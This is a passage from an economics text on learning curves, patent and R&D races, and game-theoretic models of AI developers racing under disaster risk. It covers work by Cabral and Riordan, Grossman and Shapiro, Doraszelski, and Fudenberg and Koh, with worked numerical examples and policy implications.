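Learning by doing has much the same effect as costly output adjustment. Jun and Vives point out that when know-how stays within the firm, a price cut wins sales that lower the firm's future costs and keep its rival's high.

The standard model comes from *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994). Two firms sell to a sequence of buyers who each want one unit and differ in which product they prefer. A firm's unit cost falls with the number of units it has sold until it reaches the bottom of its learning curve. The state consists of both firms' past sales, and the firms set new prices for each buyer. Cabral and Riordan prove that the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium is unique. They also find that the firm that is ahead is more likely to make the next sale if firms are very patient or very impatient, but there are counterexamples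 at intermediate levels of patience.

A version with two buyers can be solved by hand. A buyer chooses firm i with probability 1/2 + (p_j − p_i)/2. Both firms start with a unit cost of 3, and a firm's first sale reduces its cost to 2.40. With one buyer left, firm i charges 1 + (2c_i + c_j)/3 and has an expected profit of (1 + (c_j − c_i)/3)²/2. The second buyer is therefore worth 0.72 to the firm that made the first sale and 0.32 to the other. Without learning, the second buyer would be worth 0.50 to each firm.

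Without discounting, making the first sale is worth an extra 0.40. Of this, 0.22 comes from building an advantage (0.72 instead of 0.50) and 0.18 from denying one to the rival (0.50 instead of 0.32). Each firm sets its first price as if its cost were 0.40 lower, so the first buyer pays 3.60 instead of 4.00. The firms lose more from this competition than they gain from learning, so each expects a total profit of 0.82, compared with 1.00 without learning. Cabral and Riordan likewise found that learning can leave firms worse off, although it always benefits society as a whole.

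Prices for the same buyer are strategic complements here. If one firm charges 0.10 more, the other's best response rises by 0.05. But raising the price to the first buyer lowers the rival's expected price to the second. A firm that raises its first price by 0.10 is 5 percentage points less likely to make that sale, which makes its rival more likely to make it and learn from it. The rival charges the second buyer 3.60 if it has learned and 3.80 if it has not, so its expected second price falls by 0.01.

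The lost motive to compete can also cancel complementarity within a period. In an example with three buyers, only a firm's first sale teaches it anything. When competing for the second buyer, both firms would charge 3.60 if neither had learned. If one firm has learned, it charges 3.39. Ordinary complementarity would then lead the other firm to cut its price by 0.10. But a sale is now worth only 0.18 to this other firm, because the best it can do is draw level. This raises its price by 0.11, so it charges 3.61. If firms are less patient, with a discount factor below about 0.97, it charges less than it would if neither firm had learned.

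How much firms have left to learn also matters a lot. Suppose a second sale would cut a firm's cost by another 0.60. The next table shows the value to each firm of winning the second of three sales rather than losing it to the rival.

| Firm's position | No more to learn after one sale | Another 0.60 to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Level, both with no sales | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One sale ahead | 0.22 | 0.48 |
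| One sale behind | 0.18 | 0.32 |

A firm that gets ahead reduces its effort if learning ends early, but if learning continues, its lead gives it more reason to keep up its effort and its rival less. Athey and Schmutzler include learning by doing in their analysis of investment and note forces that can work against a leader: its investments may be less effective than its rival's, and sufficiently patient firms may behave differently.

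### When know-how leaks

All this assumes that firms learn only from their own sales. If a firm also gets a fraction s of the cost reduction generated by its rival's sales, the negative effect across buyers is proportional to 1 − s, so it disappears when s = 1.

In a market where firms choose quantities, leakage can change the sign. Take the market of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, and suppose each unit that a firm produced last year reduces its own unit cost this year by θ and its rival's by sθ. If x_i and x_j are last year's outputs, this year's output is

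q_i = [(a − A) + θ(2 − s)x_i + θ(2s − 1)x_j] / (3b).

If more than half of the know-how from production leaks to rivals, a rival's higher output last year raises a firm's output this year. Learning can therefore make outputs strategic complements across years, although outputs in the same year are strategic substitutes. It hardly ever makes outputs in the same year complements. Even with complete leakage, an extra unit of output would have to cut next year's unit cost by more than twice the amount it lowers this year's price.

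A government that wants one developer's slowdown to spread might therefore hope that know-how leaks between developers. The rival would still partly offset the slowdown at first, because it would face less competition. It would slow down only as it began to lack the knowledge it would have gained from the other developer.

### Forgetting and multiple equilibria

*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and colleagues, 2010) adds the possibility that firms lose know-how, for example when experienced workers leave. Each firm's know-how has 30 levels. A firm gains a level when it makes a sale, and the more know-how it has, the more likely it is to lose a level. In the leading examples, unit cost falls by 15% with every doubling of know-how, from 10 at the lowest level to about 5.30 at level 15, and then stays constant.

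Without forgetting, the equilibrium is unique. Know-how can then only rise, so one can work backwards from the state in which both firms have finished learning. Forgetting allows the firms to return to earlier states, so there is no final state to work backwards from, and Besanko and colleagues found as many as nine equilibria for some parameter values.

In some of these equilibria, prices vary little with the firms' relative positions, and the firms end up with similar know-how. In others, prices fall sharply whenever the firms are level or nearly level, because each expects that whoever falls behind will stop competing hard. One firm then pulls ahead and prices recover. Both kinds can exist with the same learning curve and the same rate of forgetting. The firms' expectations determine whether a lead is worth cutting prices for, so a regulator could not predict from cost data alone how firms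 will respond to a policy.

Even a regulator that knew which equilibrium it faced would have trouble deciding what to forbid. *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) shows that firms with learning curves may rationally engage in predation, but that a price below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of it. It also concludes that a ban could help or harm consumers, depending on the market. In the two-buyer example, nearly half of the first buyer's discount serves to keep the rival from learning, even though the price of 3.60 is well above the cost of 3. A rule that stopped firms from acting on this motive would harm consumers, because the first buyer would pay 3.78 and the second would be no better off.

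### Feedback in AI research

AI developers have an unusual form of learning by doing, because they can use the systems they build to help build the next ones. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that as of August its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

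The share of work that a model leads doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose, generously, that the 26% is the share of researchers' time that Claude has taken over, and that this work now takes no time. If people still do the rest one task after another at their old pace, research can go at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The same calculation gives a limit of 2 for a 50% share and 5 for an 80% share, so the feedback could become much stronger if the share continues to rise. The true effect in August may have been smaller than 1.35, since supervision takes time, or larger, since Claude may also speed up work that people lead.

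A single company's share also leaves out how much of the benefit reaches its rivals. Developers sell access to their models, and a competitor that can use a model for its own research gets part of the speed-up without having built it. This makes one developer's progress less likely to discourage another. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use prevents rivals from benefiting in this way.

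If the feedback stays private and continues to grow, AI development resembles the learning curve on which there is always more to learn. When one of two evenly matched developers pauses, the other then gets ahead and has more reason to press on, as in the rise from 0.40 to 0.48. If the feedback soon reaches a limit, the developer that gets ahead has less reason to press on, as in the fall from 0.40 to 0.22. The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months shows no sign of a limit yet, but two readings from one company, on a scale that its own models apply, are weak evidence for deciding which case holds.

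## Multi-stage races in which the lead can change

A developer that falls behind in a race for a single prize may soon have little left to compete for, whereas a firm that falls behind on a learning curve can still sell to later customers. A lead therefore affects how each developer responds to the other's effort. In some races, effort is a strategic complement for the leader, which increases its effort when its rival does, and a strategic substitute for the follower, which reduces its effort when its rival increases theirs. The two developers swap responses whenever the lead changes.

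### A best-of-three race

Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 1, which goes to the first to win two battles. In each battle, both choose at the same time how much to spend, and neither recovers its spending. A laboratory that spends x against a rival's y wins the battle with probability x/(x + y).

What a laboratory has at stake in a battle is the value of winning it minus the value of losing it. If the laboratory's stake is A and its rival's is B, the laboratory maximises Ax/(x + y) − x. At the optimum Ay/(x + y)² = 1, and the rival's condition is Bx/(x + y)² = 1. Solving the two together gives

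x = A²B/(A + B)² and y = AB²/(A + B)².

One can now work backwards from the last battle.

1. At 1-1, the winner gets 1 and the loser nothing, so both stakes are 1 and both efforts are 0.25. Each laboratory's value is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

2. At 1-0, the leader gets 1 if it wins and 0.25 if it loses, so its stake is 0.75. The follower gets 0.25 or nothing, so its stake is 0.25. The leader spends 0.141, the follower spends 0.047, and the leader wins with probability 0.75. The leader's value is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.141 = 0.672, and the follower's is 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.047 = 0.016.

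3. At 0-0, each laboratory's stake is 0.672 − 0.016 = 0.656. Each spends 0.164, and its value is 0.016 + 0.656/2 − 0.164 = 0.180.

| Position | Own effort | Rival's effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 0-0 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| Ahead | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.672 |
| Behind | 0.047 | 0.141 | 0.016 |
| Level at 1-1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A step forward is worth 0.492 if the rival has made none (0.672 − 0.180) and 0.234 if the rival has made one (0.250 − 0.016). The two laboratories' steps are therefore substitutes in continuation value. A laboratory that takes the first step leaves its rival with a one-in-eight chance of the prize and little reason to spend, so the leader can win the rest of the race cheaply. If a laboratory only draws level, the two sides spend half the prize between them in the final battle. If each laboratory could buy a step before the race for 0.3, exactly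 one would do so in any pure-strategy equilibrium.

Within a battle, the sign of a laboratory's response depends on whether it is ahead. If its rival spends y, a laboratory's best response is to spend x = √(Ay) − y. The slope of this response is (x − y)/(2y), which is positive only if the laboratory spends more than its rival. At 1-0, the slope is 1 for the leader and −1/3 for the follower. If the follower cuts its spending by 0.01, the leader also cuts by about 0.01, but if the leader cuts by 0.01, the follower spends about 0.003 more. When the laboratories are level, the slope is zero, so neither responds to a small change by the other. The slope is positive under the same condition as in Loury's lump-sum race because each battle is a version of that race with a hazard rate proportional to spending and no discounting.

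### When a small lead ends the race

The follower in this example keeps trying, though not very hard. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a follower would give up altogether. In their first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has already spent on research, and every active firm pays the same running cost. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms that both stayed to the end would lose money.

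Suppose that firm 1 starts a day before firm 2. Each firm would eventually have enough experience to break even by staying to the end, even against an active rival, but firm 1 would reach that point first. From then on firm 1 would never leave, so firm 2 would have to. Because both firms can foresee this, firm 1 has no reason to leave earlier, and firm 2 drops out at once, even though it could still make the discovery first by luck, perhaps with almost as good a chance as firm 1.

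The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. All active firms gain experience at the same speed, so the follower can win by luck but can never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues relax this in two ways. In one, firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one, and a follower that makes the preliminary invention first takes the lead. Depending on the parameters, the follower may quit at the start, compete until a certain date, or stay in the race unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early enough.

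In the other version, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Each period, a firm can stand still, take one step or take two, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps in total wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

Suppose the leader needs one more step to finish and the follower needs two. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower would take two and tie. If the leader were certain to take two, the follower would quit, and the leader would then prefer to take one, which requires less effort. In equilibrium, both therefore randomise, with the leader taking one step with probability 0.6 and the follower quitting with probability 0.6. The leader's expected payoff is 7 and the follower's is 0. As at 1-0 in the best-of-three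 race, the leader has more reason to work hard if the follower works hard, but the follower has less reason to work hard if the leader does.

Progress is a substitute here too, because a firm gains less from advancing when its rival has already advanced. When two firms each have two steps left, both take them at once, and each has an expected payoff of 2. Being one step closer to the end would raise a firm's expected payoff from 2 to 7. If its rival already had only one step left, the same advance would raise it only from 0 to 2.

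A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader finishes at the pace that costs it least. As the delay in observing rivals shrinks to zero, any lead makes the follower quit. Secrecy therefore keeps this race competitive, and a rule requiring developers to disclose their progress promptly could end the competition sooner.

### Races in which the leader works harder

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, which appeared in a journal in 1987, add one intermediate result to Lee and Wilde's patent race. A firm must complete two equally difficult phases, and each firm knows immediately when the other has completed one. Firms pay a running cost for a chosen hazard rate in their current phase. The square-root example of Lee and Wilde's race, with a prize of 3 and a discount rate of 0.1, shows what the extra phase does. (The calculation leaves out the fixed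 running cost in the full model.)

| Position | Hazard rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Level, neither has the intermediate result | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Ahead | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Behind | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Level, both have the intermediate result | 1.03 | 0.94 |

Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works harder than the follower. They also prove that both speed up if the follower draws level, because the leader then has more to lose and the follower more to gain. When one firm first gets ahead, either firm could speed up or slow down. In their simulations, the leader typically sped up and the follower slowed down, as in the table.

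Completing a phase is worth 1.07 if the rival has not completed one and 0.75 if it has, so the two firms' progress is again substitutable. Yet each firm's best hazard rate rises with its rival's in every position, even when the firm is behind. In the best-of-three race, the follower responded in the opposite direction because it paid a lump sum for each battle.

Because effort is complementary but progress is substitutable, a slowdown by the leader has opposing effects on how hard the firms work. Suppose the leader slows to a hazard rate of 0.40 and commits to it for as long as it is ahead. The follower slows from 0.38 to 0.35, as one-shot complementarity implies. But the chance that the follower draws level before the leader finishes rises from 36% to 47%, and if it does, both firms work at a hazard rate of 1.03 in the final phase.

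Sharing knowledge has a similar drawback. If the leader licensed the intermediate result to the follower, the firms' combined hazard rate would rise from 1.04 to 2.06, while their joint value would barely change (from 1.86 to 1.88). A patent on the intermediate result would instead force the follower out of the final phase, and the leader would then slow to 0.46. But the firms would compete harder for that patent, each working at 0.72 instead of 0.53 in the first phase. A policy that slows a race once one firm is ahead can therefore intensify the competition for the lead.

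Harris and Vickers (1987) studied a related race with several stages. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, groups it with models in which each stage takes a random amount of time and the follower spends less than the leader. In these models, the follower slows down as it falls further behind, while the leader may or may not speed up as its lead grows. Harris and Vickers had earlier modelled a race without randomness, in which all firms but one quit at the start. When the stages are uncertain, the follower has a reason to stay because it might still catch up.

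### Races in which the follower works harder

In all these multi-stage models, a leader must make a fresh effort to complete its next stage. Doraszelski drops this assumption and finds that the follower often works harder. A firm in his model has a hazard rate of

λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current effort and z its stock of knowledge. Current effort may produce the discovery immediately, but it also adds to the stock, which can produce the discovery later. One interpretation is a laboratory that grows bacterial cultures. It can make a discovery from the cultures already growing even if it starts no new ones.

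A firm with a large stock of knowledge can reduce its effort, which Doraszelski calls the pure knowledge effect. This contrasts with what Grossman and Shapiro call the pure progress effect, in which a firm works harder as it gets closer to the prize. When γ = 0, the race is memoryless, so neither firm can be ahead.

The model has no general algebraic solution, so Doraszelski approximated the firms' value functions numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters, discarding a few per cent because of numerical problems. In half of the combinations, ψ = 1, so each unit of knowledge adds equally to the hazard rate, and the follower always spent more than the leader. In the other half, ψ = 2, so knowledge has increasing returns. A firm with little knowledge then has less reason to add to it, and the follower spent more from every position in only 13% of these cases. The gap in knowledge still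 narrowed from every position in 68% of them. In many of the cases knowledge decays over time, and the leader loses more because it has more knowledge.

A follower can catch up and still lose the race. In one simulation with ψ = 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the long-run level of knowledge and the follower starts with none. The follower wins 14% of the races that end very early and 28% over the whole simulation. The leader can ease off because doing so reduces its chance of winning by relatively little.

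Doraszelski also examines intertemporal complementarity, or how a firm's effort changes when its rival knows more. With ψ = 1, a firm responds to a rival's extra knowledge with more effort if its own knowledge stock is large enough, and with less otherwise. The response depends on the firm's own stock rather than its rank, so either a leader or a follower may respond with more effort. It also depends on the size of the prize. In one example, a rival's extra knowledge reduced a firm's effort when the prize was 0.00435 and increased it when the prize was 0.435. A better-informed rival is likely to end the race soon, so a firm that increases its effort will not have to pay for it for long. With a large prize, slowing one firm's accumulation of knowledge could therefore slow the other firm later.

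The models also differ on when competition is fiercest. Grossman and Shapiro's firms work hardest when they are level in the final phase. Doraszelski finds that, for a given total stock of knowledge and ψ = 1, firms spend most when their stocks are unequal. He explains that the outcome of a multi-stage race is largely decided once one firm pulls ahead, so firms compete hardest while they are level. He leaves open what would happen in his model if the hazard rate multiplied past and current work instead of adding them, which would make knowledge useless without further effort. If this gave the leader more reason to work than the follower, he expects the pattern would shift towards leaders outspending followers.

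Khanna (1995) found that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up when they fell behind the technological frontier, and Lerner (1997) found that disk-drive firms behind the industry leader were more likely to innovate. But firms in these industries launch one product after another, so a firm that loses one round can still win the next. Followers therefore have a reason to persist that they would not have in a race for a single final prize.

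### General conditions for a growing lead

Athey and Schmutzler look for conditions under which leaders invest more, whatever the details of the market. A firm's state in their model could be its quality or how far it has cut its costs. Leaders invest at least as much as followers if these conditions hold.

1. Investments are strategic substitutes.

2. A firm has more reason to invest when its own state is higher.

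3. A firm has less reason to invest when a rival's state is higher.

4. Investment does not cost leaders much more than it costs followers.

The firms must also differ only in their states, so that if two firms swapped states, they would swap profits. There must also be essentially one equilibrium. These conditions are sufficient if firms are short-sighted. If firms commit to a whole investment schedule in advance, a similar result holds under some further conditions.

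The cost-then-price market from earlier satisfies the first three conditions. Suppose one firm has already cut its unit cost to 1 while the other's is still 2, and each can now cut its cost by 1.

| Firm | Gain if the rival does not cut | Gain if the rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, from 1 to 0 | 6.25 | 6.13 |
| Follower, from 2 to 1 | 5.69 | 5.57 |

The leader gains more from a cost cut because it sells more units. Before either firm acts, a cut would gain the leader 6.25 and the follower 5.69, a difference of 0.56. If a cut costs 6, only the leader makes one. Because the investments are strategic substitutes, the leader's advantage grows once it plans to cut and the follower does not. The follower's gain then drops to 5.57 while the leader's stays at 6.25, so the difference rises to 0.68. With strategic complements, the leader's investment would instead encourage the follower to invest.

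For two firms, the proof reverses the order on one firm's strategies to make the game supermodular, then compares the game in which firm 1 is ahead with the one in which firm 2 is ahead. Moving the lead from firm 2 to firm 1 raises firm 1's investment and lowers firm 2's. Since the two games are mirror images, the firm that is ahead must invest at least as much as the one behind.

Complementarity does not always let the follower close the gap. Athey and Schmutzler prove that short-sighted leaders invest more than followers even when investments are complements, provided that the second and third conditions hold, leaders' costs are not too high, and each firm's payoff has a single peak in its own investment. Grossman and Shapiro's leader likewise works harder than the follower, even though each firm's best effort rises with its rival's.

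The fourth condition often fails in patent races. *Innovation and the Emergence of Market Dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler 1999), an earlier version of the same work, contrasts small improvements with races for a new technology that takes every firm to the same level. A follower then gets a larger improvement for the same spending. In the paper's example, a technology that lowers unit cost to 0 is worth 6.25 to the leader and 11.82 to the follower if the other firm does not adopt it. If the technology costs both firms the same, the follower is willing to pay nearly twice as much. Doraszelski's model gives followers a different advantage and violates the second condition, because a firm with more knowledge has less reason to work.

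When two far-sighted firms respond to each other and have quadratic payoffs, Athey and Schmutzler still find that the leader invests more over a fixed number of periods. With three firms, two rivals' investments also affect what the third will do later, which can make those investments less substitutable. If firms are patient enough, this effect can overturn the result. Frontier AI has more than two developers, all investing for distant rewards, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a lead there to grow.

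### Turnover at the AI frontier

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of lead at the AI frontier between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Such turnover is hard to reconcile with races in which a small lead makes everyone else quit. In the best-of-three race, the laboratory that wins the first battle loses the prize only one time in eight. At those odds, 17 reversals in a row would be extremely unlikely. The simplest explanation is that AI developers do not meet the assumptions behind such races. Several may expect to make a profit even if none drops out, and a developer that is behind on one model can still hope to lead on the next.

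The number of lead changes is much less useful for choosing between the remaining models. Frequent changes could mean that followers work harder, as in Doraszelski's model. They could also mean that evenly matched developers take turns being lucky, even though whoever is ahead works harder. Or they could result simply from release dates. Suppose two developers progress at the same steady rate and each releases a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks after the other. Each release would beat the other developer's latest model, so the lead would change every seven weeks even though neither developer's research was ever ahead.

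To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how much effort developers make when they are ahead and when they are behind. A developer's spending might rise after it loses the lead only because all developers' spending is rising, so one would have to compare the increase with the new leader's spending over the same weeks.

Turnover in the lead affects how a government could use these results. If the best-of-three race described AI development, slowing the follower would also slow the leader, but slowing the leader would make the follower work harder. A rule that singled out one developer because of its current position could take months to negotiate. Since the median tenure in the lead is seven weeks, that developer might well have changed position before the rule took effect, and its rivals could then respond in the opposite way from what the government had planned for.

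## An AI race in which stopping is final

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, indicated that he would probably advocate a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what would make two rivals stop. The firms in their model choose only how far to go, unlike the developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who choose how careful to be.

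Both firms start level and advance at the same speed, so neither can pull ahead while both are still racing. This removes the changes of lead that complicate multi-stage races, leaving the simpler question of whether one firm's decision to stop makes the other stop sooner.

Firm i's technology x_i rises by one unit per unit of time until the firm stops, after which it can never restart. The firm earns profit at a rate π(x_i, x_j), which rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster occurs at hazard rate λ(x), where x, the frontier, is the higher of the two technology levels. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. If both firms stop before a disaster occurs, the risk ends and they keep earning profits at the rates set by their final technology levels.

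Suppose the rival has already stopped. If the other firm continues for a short time dt, it raises all its later profits by a proportion (∂log π/∂x_i)dt, and it loses them all with probability λdt. It therefore continues as long as

∂log π/∂x_i > λ(x_i).

The left side is the firm's marginal log profit. The discount rate cancels because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of later profits.

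### Substitutes in levels, complements in logarithms

Fudenberg and Koh assume that profits are log-supermodular, so a more advanced rival never lowers a firm's marginal log profit. This is compatible with technologies that are substitutes in ordinary profits, as one of their examples shows. The market is the quantity-setting one of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, with price a − bQ and no leakage of research. Firm i, whose unit cost c_i falls as its technology improves, earns

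(a − 2c_i + c_j)²/(9b).

If cost falls with technology as c₀e^(−δx), the cross partial of profit in the two technologies is −4δ²c_ic_j/(9b), which is negative. The cross partial of log profit is 4δ²c_ic_j/(a − 2c_i + c_j)², which is positive. The figures below use a = 5 and b = 1.

| Rival's unit cost | Profit at own cost of 1 | Profit at own cost of 0.5 | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78 | 2.78 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
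| 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.25 | 0.89 | 1.65 |

When a rival's cost is lower, a firm gains less from cutting its own cost, as in the earlier price market. But the firm's existing profit falls by an even larger proportion, so the ratio of the gain to existing profit rises.

The ratio matters here because the probability of survival multiplies profit. Suppose the cost cut carries a 38% chance of disaster. Against a rival with a cost of 1, the cut lowers the firm's expected profit from 1.78 to 0.62 × 2.78 = 1.72, so the firm declines. Against a rival with a cost of 0.5, the firm goes ahead because it has less profit to lose, and the cut raises its expected profit from 1.36 to 1.40.

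Now suppose the cost cut is safe but the firm must pay 0.95 per period for it. The firm would then make the cut only if its rival had not. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pay nothing to develop their technology, so only the fear of disaster can restrain them. AI developers also pay for data centres and staff. If these costs limit a developer more than the risk does, the complementarity can disappear, as it did when a lump-sum cost replaced the running cost in the patent race.

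### The ceiling and the floor

Fudenberg and Koh prove by working backwards that, with instant observation, the frontier cannot pass a ceiling T in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. This ceiling is the lowest level at which the marginal log profit of two tied firms, ∂log π(T, T)/∂x_i, no longer exceeds the hazard λ(T).

1. Suppose one firm stopped at or below the ceiling and the other has just reached it. By log-supermodularity, the second firm's marginal log profit is no higher than it would be in a tie, so this firm stops too.

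2. If both firms reach the ceiling and one stops, the other therefore stops immediately.

3. A firm that continues past the ceiling can hope for nothing better than a rival that stays where it is. Even then, the extra profit would not justify the risk. Stopping is better, since it also makes the rival stop.

The floor is the lowest level at which marginal log profit no longer exceeds the hazard when the rival's technology is at zero. The last firm to stop faces a rival whose technology is at zero or higher, so it has at least as much reason to continue. The frontier could end below the floor only if both firms stopped at the same moment, but then either firm would do better to wait an instant and go on alone.

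Fudenberg and Koh's main example is a contest for market share. Firm i earns a share e^(γx_i)/(e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂)) of a prize that grows as e^(βx_i), so its marginal log profit is β + γ(1 − share). The hazard is λ₀e^(κx). Let prize growth β be 0.3, share sensitivity γ be 1, the initial hazard λ₀ be 0.2 and hazard growth κ be 0.4. In a tie, each firm has half the market and a marginal log profit of 0.8. The ceiling is therefore

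(1/0.4) log(0.8/0.2) = 3.47.

With the rival at zero, the condition is 0.3 + 1/(e^x + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4x), which puts the floor at 1.91.

The probability of disaster before the frontier reaches a given level follows from the cumulative hazard up to that level. It is 78% at the ceiling and 44% at the floor. If the firms could commit to a common stopping level, they would choose 1.01, where the probability is 22%. Neither gains market share when both advance together, so they would stop once the hazard reached the prize's growth rate, 0.3. Even the lowest conceivable equilibrium is well past that level.

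A unilateral stop shortens the race in this example. If one firm stops at the beginning, the other stops at 1.91 instead of 3.47. If one stops at 2, the other stops at 2.79, and the probability of disaster is 64%. A government that pays one developer to quit for good would therefore get part of the response expected under one-shot complementarity, though the other developer would not cut back as much as the first. If profits were e^(αx_i − βx_j), the other firm would not respond, because its marginal log profit would be α wherever its rival stopped.

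### How much of monotone theory remains

If marginal log profit rises at every tie, the ceiling rises or stays the same. The floor does the same if marginal log profit against a rival at zero rises. A higher hazard lowers both bounds.

These results imply that a policy that makes the technology safer can make disaster more likely. In the contest, doubling the initial hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling from 3.47 to 1.73 and the probability of disaster at the ceiling from 78% to 63%. A safety technique that halved the hazard at every level of technology would raise this probability from 63% to 78%, because the firms would use the extra safety to go further. In the quantity-setting example, a larger market shortens the race because a cost reduction adds proportionally less to profits that are already high. With δ = 1, c₀ = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.5, raising a from 5 to 8 lowers the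 ceiling from 0.59 to 0.12.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that in equilibrium the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different levels, both below it. The August revision of *Racing to Ruin* adds an exact test: every equilibrium ends at the ceiling if and only if a firm earns more by stopping there than by stopping first at any lower level, given its rival's best response.

The proof starts from the assumption that a firm sometimes stops first below the ceiling. This is worthwhile only if waiting is dangerous, so the rival must sometimes plan to stop first at a later point, where the firm would earn no more even by stopping second than it earns by stopping first now. The rival needs the same kind of reason to stop at that later point, so each stop requires another that is later and less attractive. This sequence cannot end, so the assumption must be false.

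The next table shows results for different sensitivities of market shares to relative technology. The last two columns describe an equilibrium in which one designated firm is free to stop first.

| Share sensitivity γ | Floor | Ceiling | Where the firms stop | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | Both at 1.01 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | Both at 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 3.92 and 4.17 | 88% |

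When γ rises from 1 to 2, the ceiling rises but the floor falls. In a steep contest, a firm whose rival is still at zero already has nearly the whole market, so it gains little by continuing.

The last row also shows why the equilibria need not form a lattice. There are two equilibria of this kind, one for each choice of designated firm. In a supermodular game there would also be an equilibrium at least as high as both, in which each firm stopped at 4.17 or later. That is not an equilibrium here, because either firm would prefer to stop first at 3.92 and so make its rival stop earlier. There is therefore no highest equilibrium, even though log profits are supermodular and, the later one firm stops, the further the remaining firm goes.

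### When news of a stop arrives late

The proof of the ceiling relies on a firm seeing immediately that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that news of a stop arrives at rate ω, so the mean delay is 1/ω. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business to its rival, which is still improving, and the disaster can still happen.

To isolate this effect, they use the profit function e^(αx_i − βx_j) and a constant hazard λ greater than α. With instant detection, both firms would stop immediately. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 1/r, where r is the discount rate, and racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β). Stopping first is worth

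V₀ + ω(1/r − V₀)/(ω + r + λ + β),

where V₀ = 1/(r + λ + β) is what it would be worth if the rival never found out. Racing forever is an equilibrium when stopping first is worth no more than racing, which happens when ω is at most rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, racing forever is worth 1.18 and stopping together is worth 10. The threshold for ω is 1/15, so endless racing is an equilibrium only if the mean delay is at least 15 units of time. A disaster takes one unit on average. At the threshold, news of a stop has about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster, which is enough to make a firm indifferent between stopping and racing. A more dangerous technology lowers the required detection rate because it makes racing less valuable. So if two firms are rational and know it, even poor monitoring may be enough to rule out endless racing. Below the threshold, they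 can still race forever, but there are also equilibria in which they stop.

With faster news, every equilibrium in this example ends in finite time. But each firm would like to stop second, so the firms play a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop. They cannot wait long, because when the mean delay is 0.01, being second is worth only about 0.07 more than being first, while joint racing costs each firm 7.5 per unit of time. A firm that held out for 0.01 units would lose the whole advantage. Fudenberg and Koh extend this to other profit functions, provided the harm from a racing rival neither fades away nor grows without limit. If detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount of the same order as the mean delay.

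### When the rival may never stop

Doubt about whether the rival is rational is more damaging than slow news. Suppose each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops, perhaps because its managers don't believe in the danger. The odds that a firm is rational are then p/(1 − p). Rational firms can now stop in two ways.

The two racers can stop together at an agreed time, but each is then tempted to keep racing until it receives proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection reduces the loss from waiting for that proof, so stopping together requires higher odds.

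Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows. A rational rival responds sooner when detection is faster, so stopping first then requires lower odds that the rival will follow. The next table gives the odds needed for each, with the same profits and hazard as before.

| Mean delay | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | What happens at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
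| 4 | 0.074 | 0.431 | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.124 | The firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.086 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and one firm can lead the way |

Cutting the mean delay from 4 to 1 eliminates early stopping, and cutting it further to 0.5 restores it. The recovery in the last row is fragile. Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the probability that two rational firms race forever is the square of the ratio of the required to the actual odds, which is about 90% here. They find that if the odds are below 0.049, detection does not help, however fast it is.

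Odds of 0.09 mean that each firm puts the probability that its rival is rational at only 8%. With these parameters, faster detection first destroys and then restores early stopping only if this probability is between about 7% and 12%. The range depends on the stakes, and it runs from about 57% to 70% if the hazard is 0.6 and the discount rate is 0.3. Two developers could easily hold such beliefs about each other, and an inspection scheme that shortened the delay only a little could then leave them worse off.

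### More than two firms and unequal firms

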